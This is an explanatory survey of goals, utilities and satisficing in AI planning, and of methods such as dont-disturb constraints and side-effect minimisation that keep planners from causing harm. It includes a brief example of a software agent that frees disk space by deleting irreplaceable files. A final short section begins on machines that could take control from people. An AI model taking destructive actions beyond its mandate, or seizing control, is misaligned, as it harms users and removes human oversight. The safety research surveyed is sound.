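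Conversely, Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, cite their own earlier proof that two-valued utility functions are the only ones for which the plan more likely to reach the goal always has the higher expected utility. Suppose the goal is to deliver a parcel, and an on-time delivery is worth 1, a late one 0.5, and a lost parcel 0. A plan that is certain to deliver late has an expected utility of 0.5. A plan that delivers on time nine times in ten, and otherwise loses the parcel, has an expected utility of 0.9, although it is less likely to reach the goal. One can construct a pair of plans like this whenever two successes, or two failures, differ in value.

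### Two plans and three rules

In this invented example, plan A reaches the goal with probability 0.95 and costs 1, while plan B reaches it with probability 0.99 and costs 50. The last rule in the table also needs a value for the goal, set here at 100 in the same units as the costs.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any plan with a probability above 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Whichever the planner finds first |
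| Maximize the probability | 0.95 | 0.99 | B |
| Maximize value × probability − cost | 95 − 1 = 94 | 99 − 50 = 49 | A |

Under the third rule, the choice depends on how much the goal is worth. The two plans are equally good when 0.95V − 1 = 0.99V − 50, which gives V = 1,225. Above that value, the planner chooses plan B because the extra four percentage points in its chance of success are worth more than its extra cost of 49.

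A planner that maximizes the probability of reaching the goal ignores the cost of its plans. If plan C were added, with a probability of 0.991 and a cost of a million, the planner would choose it. A later example, in which a robot has to fill a cauldron, illustrates the same behaviour.

The threshold rule is less extreme, but it also ignores the resources a plan uses. If the planner finds plan B first, the robot uses 50 units when 1 would have been enough. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.96 only plan B qualifies, and at 0.995 neither does, so the robot does nothing even though plan A is worth 94. Only the third rule takes resources into account, and unlike the other two, it requires somebody to decide how much the goal is worth compared with the resources used to reach it.

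### What the two-valued translation leaves out

Wellman and Doyle consider the translation into 1 and 0 inadequate. One of their examples is the hungry monkey, a standard planning problem in which a monkey has to get some bananas. Outcomes in which it succeeds may differ in how long it took, the number and quality of the bananas, or whether the monkey slipped on a peel. Many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without. A monkey that considers only bananas is likely to choose badly, yet its behaviour would count as faultless under an analysis that treats the goal as its only preference.

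Chess seems to suit the translation better, since a player either wins or doesn't, but Wellman and Doyle note that even a chess game can end in a draw, and that some games matter more than others in a match or tournament.

The translation also covers only one goal at a time, and the obvious way to extend it to several goals fails. *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) examines what follows if calling something a goal means that every outcome with it is at least as good as every outcome without it. *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) illustrates the result with someone who wants a job with high pay and short hours. Because high pay is a goal, a well-paid job with long hours must be at least as good as a badly paid one with short hours, and because short hours are also a goal, the reverse must be true. The two jobs are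 therefore equally good, so a person who prefers the better-paid one can't state that preference without contradiction.

Doyle and colleagues prove that, with any number of independent goals, this interpretation leaves only three grades of outcome: those that meet all the goals, some of them or none, so meeting nine goals out of ten would be no better than meeting one.

Wellman and Doyle's remaining objection is that a goal in a planner usually identifies which outcomes are desirable and commits the program to pursuing them, while a utility function only identifies desirable outcomes. They do not address commitment, and they acknowledge that this makes their account of goals partial.

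### Preferred when all else is equal

Their solution is to compare outcomes only when they are otherwise the same:

*p is a goal if, for every possible combination r of the other features, the outcome "p and r" is at least as good as the outcome "not-p and r"*

If either outcome is impossible, the definition does not cover the comparison. The goal is strict if "p and r" is actually better for at least one r.

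In the building with two rooms and four boxes, the 32 states form 16 pairs, and the two states in each pair differ only in the position of box A. If "box A is in room 2" is a goal, then in each pair the state with A in room 2 is at least as good as the other. The definition applies only within a pair, so a state with A in room 2 and the other boxes in the wrong places may be worse than one with A in room 1 and the others where they belong. Similarly, the monkey can have bananas as a goal and still prefer going without them to getting them and falling badly.

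Wellman and Doyle's main example is a person who would rather not be out in the rain, would rather the dog had no fleas, and likes to wear a raincoat in the rain but not otherwise. Staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are both goals for this person, because each is an improvement whatever else is true. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because which is better depends on whether the person is out in the rain.

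Unfortunately, whether a condition counts as a goal depends on how the outcomes are divided into features. Wellman and Doyle replace "out in the rain" with two stranger features, "wearing a raincoat and not out in the rain" and "wearing no raincoat and not out in the rain". For someone who is not out in the rain, putting on a coat now changes both of these features. The definition requires all other features to stay the same, and therefore compares wearing a coat with not wearing one only in the rain. A coat is better there, so wearing a raincoat becomes a goal. Wellman and Doyle prove that for any condition that is better than its opposite in some circumstances and worse in others, one choice of features makes the condition a goal and another makes its opposite a goal.

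When a goal has an exception, the user can look for a more basic condition, such as "I am dry", or write the exception into the goal, as in "I am not out in the rain, or I am wearing a raincoat". The user can also restrict the goal to certain circumstances, as in "when I am out in the rain, I am wearing a raincoat".

Boutilier's *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals* develops a logic for this last kind of goal. It ranks complete situations from best to worst. "If A, then B" is a conditional goal when B is true in the best situations in which A is true. In one example, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. If she buys it, she ought to call and say that she is coming, and if she doesn't, she ought not to call. Arabella doesn't buy the ticket, so the best situations, in which she buys it and calls, are out of reach. In the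 best of those that remain, she doesn't call. A planner that tried to achieve as much of the original goal as possible would still have her call to say that she is coming. The ranking therefore gives guidance after the original goal has failed, which a plain goal condition does not.

### What follows from having a goal

Under Wellman and Doyle's definition, achieving a goal need not raise expected utility, because the definition holds everything else constant and an action rarely does. Suppose that getting box A into room 2 is worth 1, but pushing it there drains the robot's battery so much that the robot has a 50% chance of missing a later delivery worth 3. The push gains 1 and loses 1.5 on average, so the robot should leave the box alone, even though having A in room 2 is still a goal.

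Goals also leave many pairs of outcomes unranked. A list of goals establishes that one outcome is at least as good as another only if it meets every goal that the other meets and the two are alike in all other respects. Suppose there are three goals, to have each of boxes A, B and C in room 2. Moving A and B is at least as good as moving A alone, but the goals don't determine whether moving A is better than moving B, or even whether moving B and C is better than moving A. The eight possible combinations of met and unmet goals form 28 pairs, and the goals rank 19 of them. With ten boxes, they rank only about 11 percent of the pairs. To choose among the rest, a planner needs information about how strongly the user prefers each goal.

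The definition also casts doubt on a basic operation of means-ends analysis. GPS and STRIPS both break a difficult goal into parts and treat each part as a goal. Doyle and colleagues show that the parts may not be goals. Suppose boxes A and B each contain half of a machine. The best outcome is to have both in room 2, the next best is to have both in room 1, and separating them is worse than either. Although "both boxes are in room 2" is then a goal, neither "box A is in room 2" nor "box B is in room 2" is one, because moving one box there while the other is in room 1 makes things worse. If a planner treats these as separate goals, pushes one box from room 1 to room 2, and then fails to push the other, the result is worse than if it had done nothing.

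Subgoals can still be useful. If the robot is almost certain to complete both pushes, the first is a sensible step even if it is not an improvement in itself. But treating the first push as partial success adds an assumption about the user's preferences that was not in the original goal.

### Accepting what is good enough

Herbert Simon had questioned whether anybody could have such complete preferences. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* appeared in an economics journal in 1955, the year he, Newell and Shaw began work on the Logic Theorist. Economists of the time described a rational person as someone who could attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank them consistently and, when an action's results were uncertain, assign a probability to each. Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people made these calculations, or could make them, in situations of any complexity.

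Simon proposed a simpler model with only two values, satisfactory (1) and unsatisfactory (0). The boundary between them is the **aspiration level**. A person first identifies some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action that can lead only to those outcomes. This procedure, called satisficing, uses the same numbers as the translation of a goal into utilities, but Simon wanted to reduce the work of making a decision. His procedure does not search for the action with the highest probability of success.

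Most of the saving comes from gathering less information. The person needs to investigate only actions that might lead to one of the chosen outcomes. Once the person finds an action that is certain to have a satisfactory result, further information cannot improve the choice, because no outcome scores higher than 1. Simon tried the method himself on two chess positions. He estimated that there were about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, and he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them. Although the experiment was rough, its result agrees with the later observation that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches.

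Simon also discussed an obvious objection. If the owner of a house considers any price above $15,000 satisfactory, then $16,000 and $25,000 count as equally good, though any sensible person would prefer $25,000. He replied that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before hearing the next. In that case the seller never chooses between the two prices. Simon added that using only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, can be a reasonable approximation if extra money is worth less and less to the seller.

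The first reply only partly succeeds, because the seller still has to decide what price to accept. A higher minimum brings in more money but risks a longer wait. Simon raised this question himself. An economist could answer it by maximizing expected utility, so satisficing may postpone the problem of finding the best choice without removing it.

In an earlier draft for the RAND Corporation, Simon (1953) also suggests accepting an action if its expected pay-off reaches a certain level, or if the probability of an unsatisfactory result is below a certain limit. "Accept any plan with a probability above 0.90" is a rule of the second type, with a limit of 0.10. He assumes that people usually take the first satisfactory option they find. A chess player who finds a way to force checkmate generally plays it without looking for another.

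In the draft, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. This partly fills the other half of Wellman and Doyle's gap, since a person who finds no satisfactory option lowers the standard until one meets it. The person can also search more widely, and Simon suggests that more persistent individuals rely more on this. If plans above 0.90 keep turning up with little effort, the standard may rise to 0.97, and plan A is no longer acceptable. A satisficer with plenty of computing power and a rising standard could therefore behave much like a maximizer.

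Satisficing also works when a person has several aims and no way to convert one into another. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate and how pleasant the work is. Under Simon's rule, they set a minimum for each and accept a job that meets all three, without having to decide how much salary a better climate is worth.

### Goals that a plan can partly reach

Haddawy and Hanks asked planners to compare the plans that reach a goal. They surveyed the proceedings of three AI planning conferences held between 1992 and 1996 and found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and defined success clearly. In 55 of them, a plan either succeeded or failed, and all plans that reached the goal were equally good. A planner that treats plans this way cannot represent ordinary requests such as "be there by noon, though slightly late is acceptable", "bring these three books, or two if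 one is checked out", or "run these errands, but save fuel".

Their alternative gives each goal its own utility function and adds another function for resources such as time and fuel. In its simplest form, the utility of an outcome is a weighted sum:

*U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + kₙUₙ + kᵣUᵣ*

Each U between U₁ and Uₙ measures how far the outcome meets one goal, and Uᵣ measures how well it conserves resources. The weights k determine how much of one the user would give up for another. The goals remain explicit conditions that a planner can use in its search. For example, the goal of having block B on top of a red block might have these values:

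| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| B is not on any block | 0 |
| B is on a block that is not red | 0.7 |
| B is on a red block | 1 |

The formula assumes that the value of meeting one goal does not depend on how far the plan meets the others. This assumption would fail for fuelling a truck and loading it if neither is any use without the other. Haddawy and Hanks treat these as a single goal, with a value of 1 if both parts are true and 0 otherwise. Goals may still conflict. If the only road to the depot is muddy, the truck may be unable to arrive both on time and clean, but the value of meeting each goal can still be independent of whether the other is met.

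In the main example, a planner has to deliver four tons of tomatoes to a warehouse within 240 minutes. Later deliveries lose value steadily and are worthless after 280 minutes. To find out how much a given quantity is worth, an interviewer asks the user questions such as "What delivery would you accept for certain, instead of an even chance of four tons or nothing?" If the user answers two tons, two tons are worth half as much as four. The truck holds only two tons, so a full delivery takes two trips. In an open truck, a fifth of the tomatoes get crushed on the mountain road, and a tenth spoil on the valley road if the sun is shining. A closed truck protects them on both roads, but loading it sometimes takes longer.

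There are 41 possible plans. DRIPS, a planner by Haddawy and colleagues, calculated the expected utility of 12 of them and chose to drive the closed truck over the mountain road twice. It skipped the others by first calculating, for each group of similar plans, the highest and lowest expected utility that any member could have. If the highest value in one group is below the lowest in another, DRIPS discards every plan in the first group.

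Some plans can be eliminated without exact values. With the closed truck, the valley road takes longer and uses more fuel than the mountain road but delivers the same amount, so it is worse for anyone who prefers early deliveries and low fuel use. Comparisons like this reduce the number of plans from 41 to 13.

Boutilier criticized an earlier version of the model, arguing that partial success is not always better than none. Missing a deadline by a little may be worse than ignoring the task, and an agent that has failed at one part of a goal should sometimes give up on the rest. The 1998 model can deal with the second case. In the example of the machine in two boxes, the user can rank "the halves are in different rooms" below "both are in room 1". The model deals less well with missed deadlines, because the value of a late delivery can fall to zero but not below. A late delivery can therefore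 be worse than none only because of the resources it uses.

### Optional goals and their weights

Later planning languages let users mark some goals as optional, or "soft", and state how much each is worth. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, added this option to the Planning Domain Definition Language for the fifth International Planning Competition. They intended it for problems with many solutions and problems in which no plan can achieve all the goals. The user gives each optional goal a penalty, which a plan incurs if it misses that goal (Gerevini and Long, 2006). The 2014 competition had a separate track for such tasks, in which a plan could be valid without achieving any particular optional goal.

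Suppose the robot in the two-room building starts in room 1 with boxes A, B and C, and having them in room 2 is worth 10, 3 and 1 respectively. Each push and each walk costs 1. The utility of a plan is the value of the goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions.

| Boxes moved | Value | Cost of actions | Utility | Penalties for boxes left behind | Cost plus penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
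| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| A | 10 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| A and B | 13 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 14 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The best plan moves A and B and leaves C, because fetching C would subtract 2 from the total the robot is maximizing and add only 1. An impossible optional goal, such as moving a box that is bolted to the floor, incurs a penalty but doesn't prevent the robot from pursuing the others.

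In every row, the utility and the last column add up to 14, so a planner that minimizes cost plus penalties chooses the same plan as one that maximizes utility. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, use this relationship to turn optional goals into ordinary ones. For each optional goal, such as having C in room 2, their translation adds a compulsory goal that the planner must settle at the end. Settling it has zero cost if C is in room 2; otherwise, the cost equals the value of the missed goal. Every goal in the new problem is compulsory, and the planner only has to find the lowest-cost plan.

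Keyder and Geffner tested the translation on problems from a planning competition. Ordinary planners that considered action costs did better on the translated problems than specialized planners did on the originals. Because optional goals can be translated this way, they add nothing to what a planner with costs can represent, although they may be more convenient for the user. Once actions have costs, the same problem can be stated either as a set of compulsory goals or as a utility to maximize.

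Giving each goal a fixed weight assumes that the goal adds the same amount whatever else the plan achieves, a limitation Wellman and Doyle had pointed out years earlier. The assumption is consistent with their definition of a goal, but goes well beyond what people usually mean by the word. If two boxes each contain half of a machine, separate weights for the boxes give the wrong answer, and the user has to attach a single weight to the pair.

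Researchers still use this approach. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026) starts with a complete plan that exceeds a budget and removes steps so that the rest can still be carried out, fits the budget and achieves goals of the highest total value. With a budget of 3, the plan for moving all three boxes would lose its last walk and its last push. Even this limited task is difficult in general, because deciding whether a shortened plan can reach a given total value is NP-complete.

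### Why planners keep their goals

Even if utilities can represent everything that goals can, and more, planners still use goals, mainly because a goal condition helps the program find a plan, while a utility function may only help it judge one. STRIPS compared the missing parts of its goal with the add lists of its operators to identify the operators worth trying. Haddawy and Hanks describe the opposite extreme, a utility function that only shows which of two finished outcomes is better. A planner with only this function has to construct complete plans, work out all their possible results, discard the worse plan and start again, with no indication of what is wrong with a plan or how to improve it.

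Goals also limit how much the planner has to consider. It can ignore facts that have no bearing on the goal and anything that happens after the goal is reached. To know when to stop, PLANEX only has to check whether the goal condition is true in its current world model, whereas a program looking for the best plan has to establish that no better one exists. In the blocks world, finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, although finding some plan is easy.

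A planner can use a goal to find good plans and a utility function to choose among them. PYRRHUS, which Mike Williamson and Steve Hanks built in the 1990s, works backward from its goals as older planners did, but doesn't stop at the first plan it finds. For each unfinished plan, it calculates the most that any completed version could be worth, based on the earliest time it could reach each goal and the least fuel it could use. PYRRHUS abandons the unfinished plan if this maximum is less than the value of the best complete plan so far.

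Haddawy and Hanks report tests of the planner PYRRHUS on 13 cargo-delivery problems. Search rules designed for finding any plan also helped PYRRHUS find the best one, and they generally saved more time in the search for the best plan. Once it had a good first plan, the program could reject weaker alternatives early. Finding the best plan was even easier than finding any plan when the deadline was so early that every plan missed it, probably because each further delay then lowered a plan's value. When the deadline was late enough for any reasonable plan to meet it, finding the best plan was consistently harder. The results are encouraging, but they come from a single type of problem, and PYRRHUS assumed that its actions always had the expected effects.

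Wellman and Doyle accept most of the computational case for goals, including that they focus the search, simplify the decision and provide a test for stopping. But they regard a goal as a useful approximation that a designer should check against the underlying preferences, which determine which plan is best. They apply the same reasoning to satisficing, and accept an aspiration level if it fits those preferences. They think the computer's limits should affect the design of the decision procedure but not the definition of a good decision.

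This reply assumes that there are underlying preferences for the goal to approximate. Simon doubted that people have a complete ranking of outcomes, and if they don't, a minimum standard for each of several aims may be all there is to know about what they want. Doyle and colleagues assume less in their logic of desire, which can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. That answers part of Simon's doubt, but the preferences may then not determine a best plan.

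The preferences among outcomes belong to the person who typed in the goal, since STRIPS has no ranking of outcomes behind its goal condition. That person usually cares about much more than the condition mentions, including any harm the robot causes on the way. The condition approximates the person's preferences well when the plans that satisfy it differ little in these other respects, but when they differ a great deal, the program may choose a plan that the person would have rejected.

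## Preventing damage on the way to the goal

A plan can reach its goal and still do harm. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives the example of a software agent that is told to reduce disk use to below 90 percent and does so by deleting files, including irreplaceable papers that nobody had backed up to tape. The paper argues that an agent should sometimes not carry out an order at all. Its title refers to a law for Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which forbids them to injure humans and overrides their duty to obey. To give planners a similar order of priority, Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of constraint to classical planning, which assumes a known initial state, predictable actions and no cause of change except the planner.

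### Dont-disturb and restore

A **dont-disturb** constraint states a condition that no step of a plan may make false. For the disk, they wrote one that amounts to this:

*dont-disturb(f is on tape, or f is a file on the disk)*

The letter f stands for any file. If s₀ is the initial state and s₁ to sₙ are the states after each step, a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) when the following holds for every way of filling in the blanks in C:

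*if C is true in s₀, then C is true in every state from s₁ to sₙ*

A partly ordered plan has to pass this test in every order it allows.

Dont-disturb constraints use the initial state as their reference point. Suppose a constraint protects the privacy of a user's files, and one file is already public. The agent may leave that file as it is but must not make any others public. An agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so these constraints can never contradict one another.

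Under dont-disturb(box B is in room 2), the robot only has to avoid moving the box out itself. A maintenance goal would also give the robot a reason to shut the door to keep the janitor from removing it.

A **restore** constraint concerns only the end of the plan. For example, an agent may decompress old mail files to search them if it compresses them again afterwards. The formal condition is:

*if C is true in s₀, then C is true in sₙ, or the goal requires C to be false*

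Dont-disturb constraints take priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over restore constraints. If the agent can free disk space only by deleting files that are not on tape, it refuses the request. If it can carry out a request only by leaving one file uncompressed, it leaves the file uncompressed. The formula allows this only when the goal itself requires an uncompressed file, but the planning procedure abandons any cleaning task it cannot complete.

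That procedure first finds a plan that reaches the goal without violating a dont-disturb constraint, then adds steps to clean up. It also checks the cleaning steps, because wiping a counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor. The procedure can miss a tidy plan. If two actions would reach the goal and the planner picks the one whose mess is permanent, it does not go back and try the other, because that could mean searching every plan. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in the cases they examined. They attributed this partly to how easy most actions in software and kitchens are to reverse.

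### Deleting paper.tex

Suppose the planner is considering a command that deletes the file paper.tex. Before adding any action to a plan, it compares each effect of the action with each dont-disturb constraint and works out when the effect would violate it. If the constraint is "P or Q" and the effect is "not P", the violation occurs when Q is false. Here the effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file on the disk, so the violation occurs when paper.tex is not on tape. The planner treats this as a threat, much as NONLIN and its successors treat an action that would delete a condition needed later in the plan. It has four possible repairs:

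| Repair | When it is available | For paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect is already true in the initial state | No, because paper.tex is on the disk |
| Confront | The effect depends on a condition that the planner can make false beforehand | No, because the command deletes the file unconditionally |
| Evade | The planner can make sure that the effect does not violate the constraint | Yes, by copying paper.tex to tape |
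| Refuse | Always | Yes, but the planner then needs another way to free space |

The planner avoids the threat by using goal regression. The file must be on tape after the deletion, and deleting a file does not put it on tape, so it must be there beforehand. The planner therefore makes "paper.tex is on tape" a subgoal and adds an action to archive the file. The final plan archives paper.tex and then deletes it, which frees the space without losing the paper.

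Confronting a threat is useful when the damage is a by-product of the action. For example, if crumbs reach the floor only when nothing catches them, a robot can hold a tray under the edge of the counter. A planner that rejects one action may still be able to fulfill the user's request with another, such as deleting a file that is already backed up on tape.

*R-HTN* (2026) draws similar distinctions among planners that have standing directives, such as staying out of a red zone, as well as assigned tasks. A "compliant" agent ignores the directives and carries out its task. Other agents check whether they are already in the zone or predict whether their plan will take them there. An adaptive agent finds another route to the goal that avoids the zone, as the evade repair does.

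### Why constraints and not utilities

Weld and Etzioni considered using a utility function to represent harm. They decided against it because the planner would then have to look for the best plan and, in the worst case, examine every plan. Their planner is satisficing, so it accepts any plan that reaches the goal and meets the constraints.

The check takes little computation. The planner runs it only when it adds an action, and the work grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the size of the constraints. Checking an action with 5 effects against constraints with 40 terms takes about 200 comparisons. The check's impact on the whole search is harder to predict. Ruling out actions leaves fewer possibilities to explore, but the safe plans may be much longer, and the planner may even search forever.

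Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that constraints can express less than utilities. Their strict order of priority doesn't allow trade-offs. A dont-disturb constraint blocks a plan that would save a thousand files but lose one, and a restore constraint is dropped when it conflicts with the goal, however large the mess. They also considered a constraint that would make an agent use as little of a resource as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least might again require examining every plan.

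They were equally cautious about having agents prevent people from harming themselves, as a computer does in a small way when it asks for confirmation before deleting all files. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also neglect its work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

A more basic limitation is that classical planning assumes the agent knows the whole initial state and that nothing else changes the world. On a real computer, the agent seldom knows that much, and other people create and delete files while it works. Weld and Etzioni also excluded general laws from the world model, so a programmer has to list every fact that each action changes, and the planner cannot detect damage missing from the list.

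Someone must also decide in advance what to protect, and it is easy to word the constraint wrongly. Suppose the agent can empty a file without deleting it. Emptying paper.tex frees disk space and leaves a file of that name on the disk, so it satisfies the constraint about tape copies even though the text is gone. To prevent this, the user would have needed a constraint on file contents and a world model that represents them.

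### Leaving everything else as it was

*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) responded to the call to arms. Yet *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) still described incomplete goals as an apparently overlooked topic in classical planning. In its method, the planner tries by default to leave everything as it was unless the goal requires a change, so the user does not have to list what to protect.

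In a STRIPS problem, they define two kinds of **side effect**:

- a fact that is false at the start and true at the end, and that is not part of the goal
- a fact that is true at the start and false at the end

If the two-room robot's goal is to get box A into room 2, a single push has three side effects under this definition: the robot is in room 2, the robot is no longer in room 1, and box A is no longer in room 1. If the robot then walks back, only the last side effect remains. A planner that minimizes side effects therefore sends the robot back to room 1 even without a restore constraint.

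Every plan for this task has the side effect that box A leaves room 1. Klassen and McIlraith (2021), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, call a side effect necessary if every plan has it and discretionary if a different plan could avoid it. They also compare incomplete goals with the frame problem. Just as STRIPS assumes that unlisted facts stay the same, they assume that the user wants to change only what the goal mentions.

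Comparing only the first and last states can miss temporary dangers. In one of their examples, a robot leaves the front door open when it goes shopping and locks it when it returns. The final state is fine, but the house was open to burglars for the whole trip. They propose adding up the changes present after every step, so a plan that closes the door on the way out scores better. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) similarly keeps a running count of the dangers that a plan has triggered.

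### Protecting what others can do

Counting changed facts gives a broken vase the same weight as a moved chair. A programmer could weight each fact separately, but Klassen and colleagues wanted a more general way to identify harmful changes. They consider what other agents, human or not, could do before the plan but not after it.

A plan has a **goal side effect** on an agent if the agent could reach some goal from the initial state and cannot reach it from the plan's final state. Given a list of goals that others may want to pursue, the score of a plan is

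*the sum of the weights of all listed goals that the plan has put out of reach*

and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest score. If each weight is the probability that the next agent to act will have that goal, the score is the probability that the plan gets in that agent's way.

Their main example is a robot truck driving to a factory across a grid. The truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals. It can clean at most three squares, and if it chooses them well, only the beaver's route to the wood remains blocked.

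The raccoon may still have to change its planned route. Klassen and colleagues call this a policy side effect, because the agent can still reach its goal but its existing way of getting there no longer works. Avoiding such side effects saves other agents from having to make a new plan.

Earlier methods for learning systems had an agent preserve its own future abilities. This doesn't always protect the abilities of people around it. A tall robot that puts a cup on a high shelf can still reach it, but a shorter person can't.

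### Turning side effects into costs

Klassen and colleagues minimized side effects without building a new planner. They made it an optional goal to leave each fact outside the original goal unchanged, with a penalty of 1 for each change. Keyder and Geffner's translation turns this into a problem that an ordinary cost-minimizing planner can solve, and the lowest-cost plan has the fewest side effects.

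Protecting other agents' goals takes more work. After reaching its own goal, the planner saves a copy of the state. From there it tries to find a plan for another agent's goal, using only that agent's actions. It then returns to the saved state and tries the next goal. Each goal it cannot reach adds that goal's weight to the total cost.

In both translations, the planner must reach its original goal even if doing so causes damage. If every route to the factory blocks the animals, it chooses the least harmful route and sends the truck anyway. Weld and Etzioni's planner would refuse then if a dont-disturb constraint protected the animals' paths. With the newer method, the user doesn't have to list facts to protect, but the robot cannot decline the task.

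They tested the translations on the truck problem and on adapted versions of three competition domains. The table totals their results for ten problems, excluding two that only add irrelevant objects to another problem. In total, the problems included 52 plans and 27 goals of other agents.

| What the planner minimized | Facts changed | Others' plans spoiled | Others' goals blocked | Planning time per problem |
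|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan cost | 77 | 40 | 6 | 0.4–0.5 s |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 | 6–20 s |
| Spoiled plans | – | 11 | – | 5–10 s |
| Blocked goals | – | – | 1 | 14–97 s |

Changing fewer facts did not reliably help other agents. In the truck problem, the number of changes fell from 17 to 13, but all three animal goals remained blocked. In another problem, the plan with fewer changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. The planner did much better when given the list of goals to protect, partly because Klassen and colleagues scored it on the same list. They also picked domains where agents could easily get in each other's way, and they present the experiments as a proof of concept.

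The times in the table exclude translation, which took up to 18 seconds. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in one problem by adding irrelevant ones, the time needed to minimize changed facts rose from 7 to 164 seconds, and translation took another 50 seconds.

The method also assumes that other agents wait until the plan ends to act, and it considers only what they can do immediately afterward. A robot that protects the goals on its list may still block goals that nobody listed. Klassen and colleagues add that someone could reverse the technique to find plans that deliberately restrict other agents.

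### Side effects against effort

In these translations, the original actions have zero cost, so a planner might choose a plan with a hundred extra steps to avoid one changed fact. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of the actions to the number of changed facts multiplied by a user-chosen weight. That number includes the changes that the goal requires.

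They give an exact method and a faster approximation. The exact method compares the final state with the initial one, as Klassen and colleagues do. The approximation charges each action for the facts that it moves away from their initial values. With a weight of 1 and a cost of 1 per action, the plans for getting box A into room 2 compare as follows:

| Plan | Cost of actions | Facts changed at the end | Exact total | Approximate total |
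|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Push A, walk back | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The approximation keeps the penalty for a change even when a later action reverses the change. It can therefore lead a planner to avoid unwanted changes, but it doesn't favor plans that undo them.

Pozanco and colleagues tested both methods on 1,847 standard planning tasks. A planner that minimized only the cost of actions solved 948. The approximation solved between 863 and 893, depending on the weight, and the exact method solved at most 138. On most tasks that the cost-only planner and a change-limiting method both solved, the cost-only plan changed just as few facts. When changes were weighted very heavily, the exact method reduced them in 46 of 123 tasks. In one satellite-scheduling task, it cut changes from 8 to 3 and raised the action cost from 9 to 12.

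These results may make ordinary planners look safer than they are, because the programmers who wrote the benchmark tasks generally represented only the facts that mattered for the goal. If a vase is missing from the world model, the number of changed facts doesn't go up when the robot breaks it.

### World models learned from data

In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) expect side effects to become a larger problem when programs learn their world models from data. A programmer who writes a world model and a goal together has to think about the relevant part of the world, and usually makes the two fit each other. A user who receives a learned model has not done this thinking.

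They describe six ways the user's goal may then leave out something important. The user may not think of a danger, may misunderstand what a term in the model refers to, or may not know that the model has a term for the damage. The model may lack such a term, or wrongly represent the damage as impossible. And a user untrained in planning may expect the program to fill in the rest with common sense, as another person would.

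Learned models could also help, because a large model may contain facts that the user never considered. A planner could then detect that its plan would break the vase and look for a different plan. This works only if the model represents vases and the ways they break, so Klassen and colleagues want learning programs to record more effects than a particular task requires. They also propose safety benchmarks for planners and programs that monitor for side effects while a robot carries out its plan. If the model has no term for the damage, offering the user several different plans may help, since a person may recognize a danger that the program cannot represent.

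Researchers have since made progress on learning such models. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) uses transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to learn STRIPS operators that standard planners can use. Some of the resulting plans fail because the learned model wrongly treats an impossible action as possible. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) describes a system that learns from images. If the system has never observed an action in a situation, it normally takes this as evidence that the action is impossible there. When the researchers removed this evidence, the model could distinguish only two states, and its planning success fell to zero. A model can also plan successfully without representing facts that its tasks never require, so success alone is poor evidence that it can detect side effects.

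Other work tries to correct the user's misunderstanding before the robot acts. *Use of Minimal Abstraction to Address Goal Underspecification* (Hopkins, 2026) presents a method that computes which side effects of a goal may be unavoidable and looks for the simplest description of the problem in which the user can reason about them. The user can then decide whether to accept them. Hopkins evaluated the method on standard planning benchmarks and in a user study.

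## Which kind of goal AI-risk arguments assume

The harm in these planning examples is small: deleted files, a broken vase, oil on an animal's path. Other writers warn about machines capable enough to take control away from people, and they too trace the danger to the machine's goal. But they use the word "goal" for several different things, so it helps to put four questions to any such argument:

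- Is the goal a condition that a state meets or fails, or a quantity to maximize?
- Does the machine store the goal apart from its world model and its search procedure?
- Does somebody supply a new goal for each problem, or does one goal last for the machine's whole life?
- Does the argument work only if the machine finds the best plan, or is any successful plan enough?

In GPS and STRIPS, a goal is a condition, such as a target expression in logic or a formula about boxes. The user enters it separately and can replace it without changing the operators or the search. The programs accept any plan that achieves the goal. Each goal lasts for one problem. When Fikes and colleagues gave STRIPS five tasks in a row, the program kept the plans from earlier tasks but not their goals.

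The answers can vary independently. PYRRHUS, a delivery planner that looked for the most valuable plan, had a quantity to maximize, but it finished once it had the best plan, and its user supplied a new quantity for each problem. A thermostat works towards a condition, a room at 20 degrees, but it keeps doing so for as long as it runs, and it has no world model.

### A proof, a chess robot and paperclips

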